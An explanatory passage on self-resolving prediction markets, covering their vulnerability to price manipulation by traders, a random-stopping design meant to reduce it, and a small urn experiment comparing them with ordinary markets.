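A *self-resolving market* uses a late forecast as the outcome. In the simplest version, the organiser closes trading at an unannounced moment and pays traders according to how far they moved the price towards its final level. Kalshi's last-price rule makes an ordinary contract work similarly when the evidence does not appear.

Traders in a self-resolving market may ignore the question and guess what the others will do, as UMA's voters can. Manipulation is also safer than in an ordinary market, where somebody who pushes the price to a false value loses money at settlement to the people who pushed it back. A self-resolving market settles at its own closing price, so if the false price lasts until closing, the people who tried to correct it lose money instead.

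Srinivasan, Karger and Chen reduce this danger in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*. Forecasters report one after another, the sequence ends at random, and the last forecast determines what most of the others earn. The last forecaster has seen all the earlier reports, so should be the best informed. If five of 50 forecasters secretly work for the company and the order is random, there is a 10% chance that one of them will be last. The company could raise that chance by opening more accounts.

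Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, tested the simple version against ordinary markets. They expected traders to answer the question as asked, because its content is the one thing each trader can be sure the others have noticed. Six people bet on the share of black balls in a virtual urn over ten rounds. In each round, the researchers randomly assigned three of them to an ordinary market, which paid according to the true share, and three to a self-resolving one. Both groups saw the same five balls drawn, one a minute, and trading stopped without warning one to two minutes after the last draw.

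The two kinds of market behaved similarly, with final prices within 18 percentage points of each other in nine of the ten rounds. The self-resolving markets had a lower average squared error, 0.012 compared with 0.033, almost entirely because the ordinary market finished round nine at 72% when the true share was 28%. Without that round, the averages are 0.013 and 0.014. The ordinary market was closer to the truth in six of the ten rounds.

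Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams say their sample was too small to show whether the two kinds of market generally perform alike. The instructions may also have nudged people towards honest betting, since they described the final price as the market's judgement of the true probability. Nobody in the experiment stood to gain from a false answer, and the researchers suggest that the slightest sign of manipulation might stop people from taking the question at face value.

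The participants also had direct evidence from the urn. People betting on an unreleased OpenAI system might have little evidence except what OpenAI had told them, and a market that settled itself would then mostly reflect how much they believed OpenAI.
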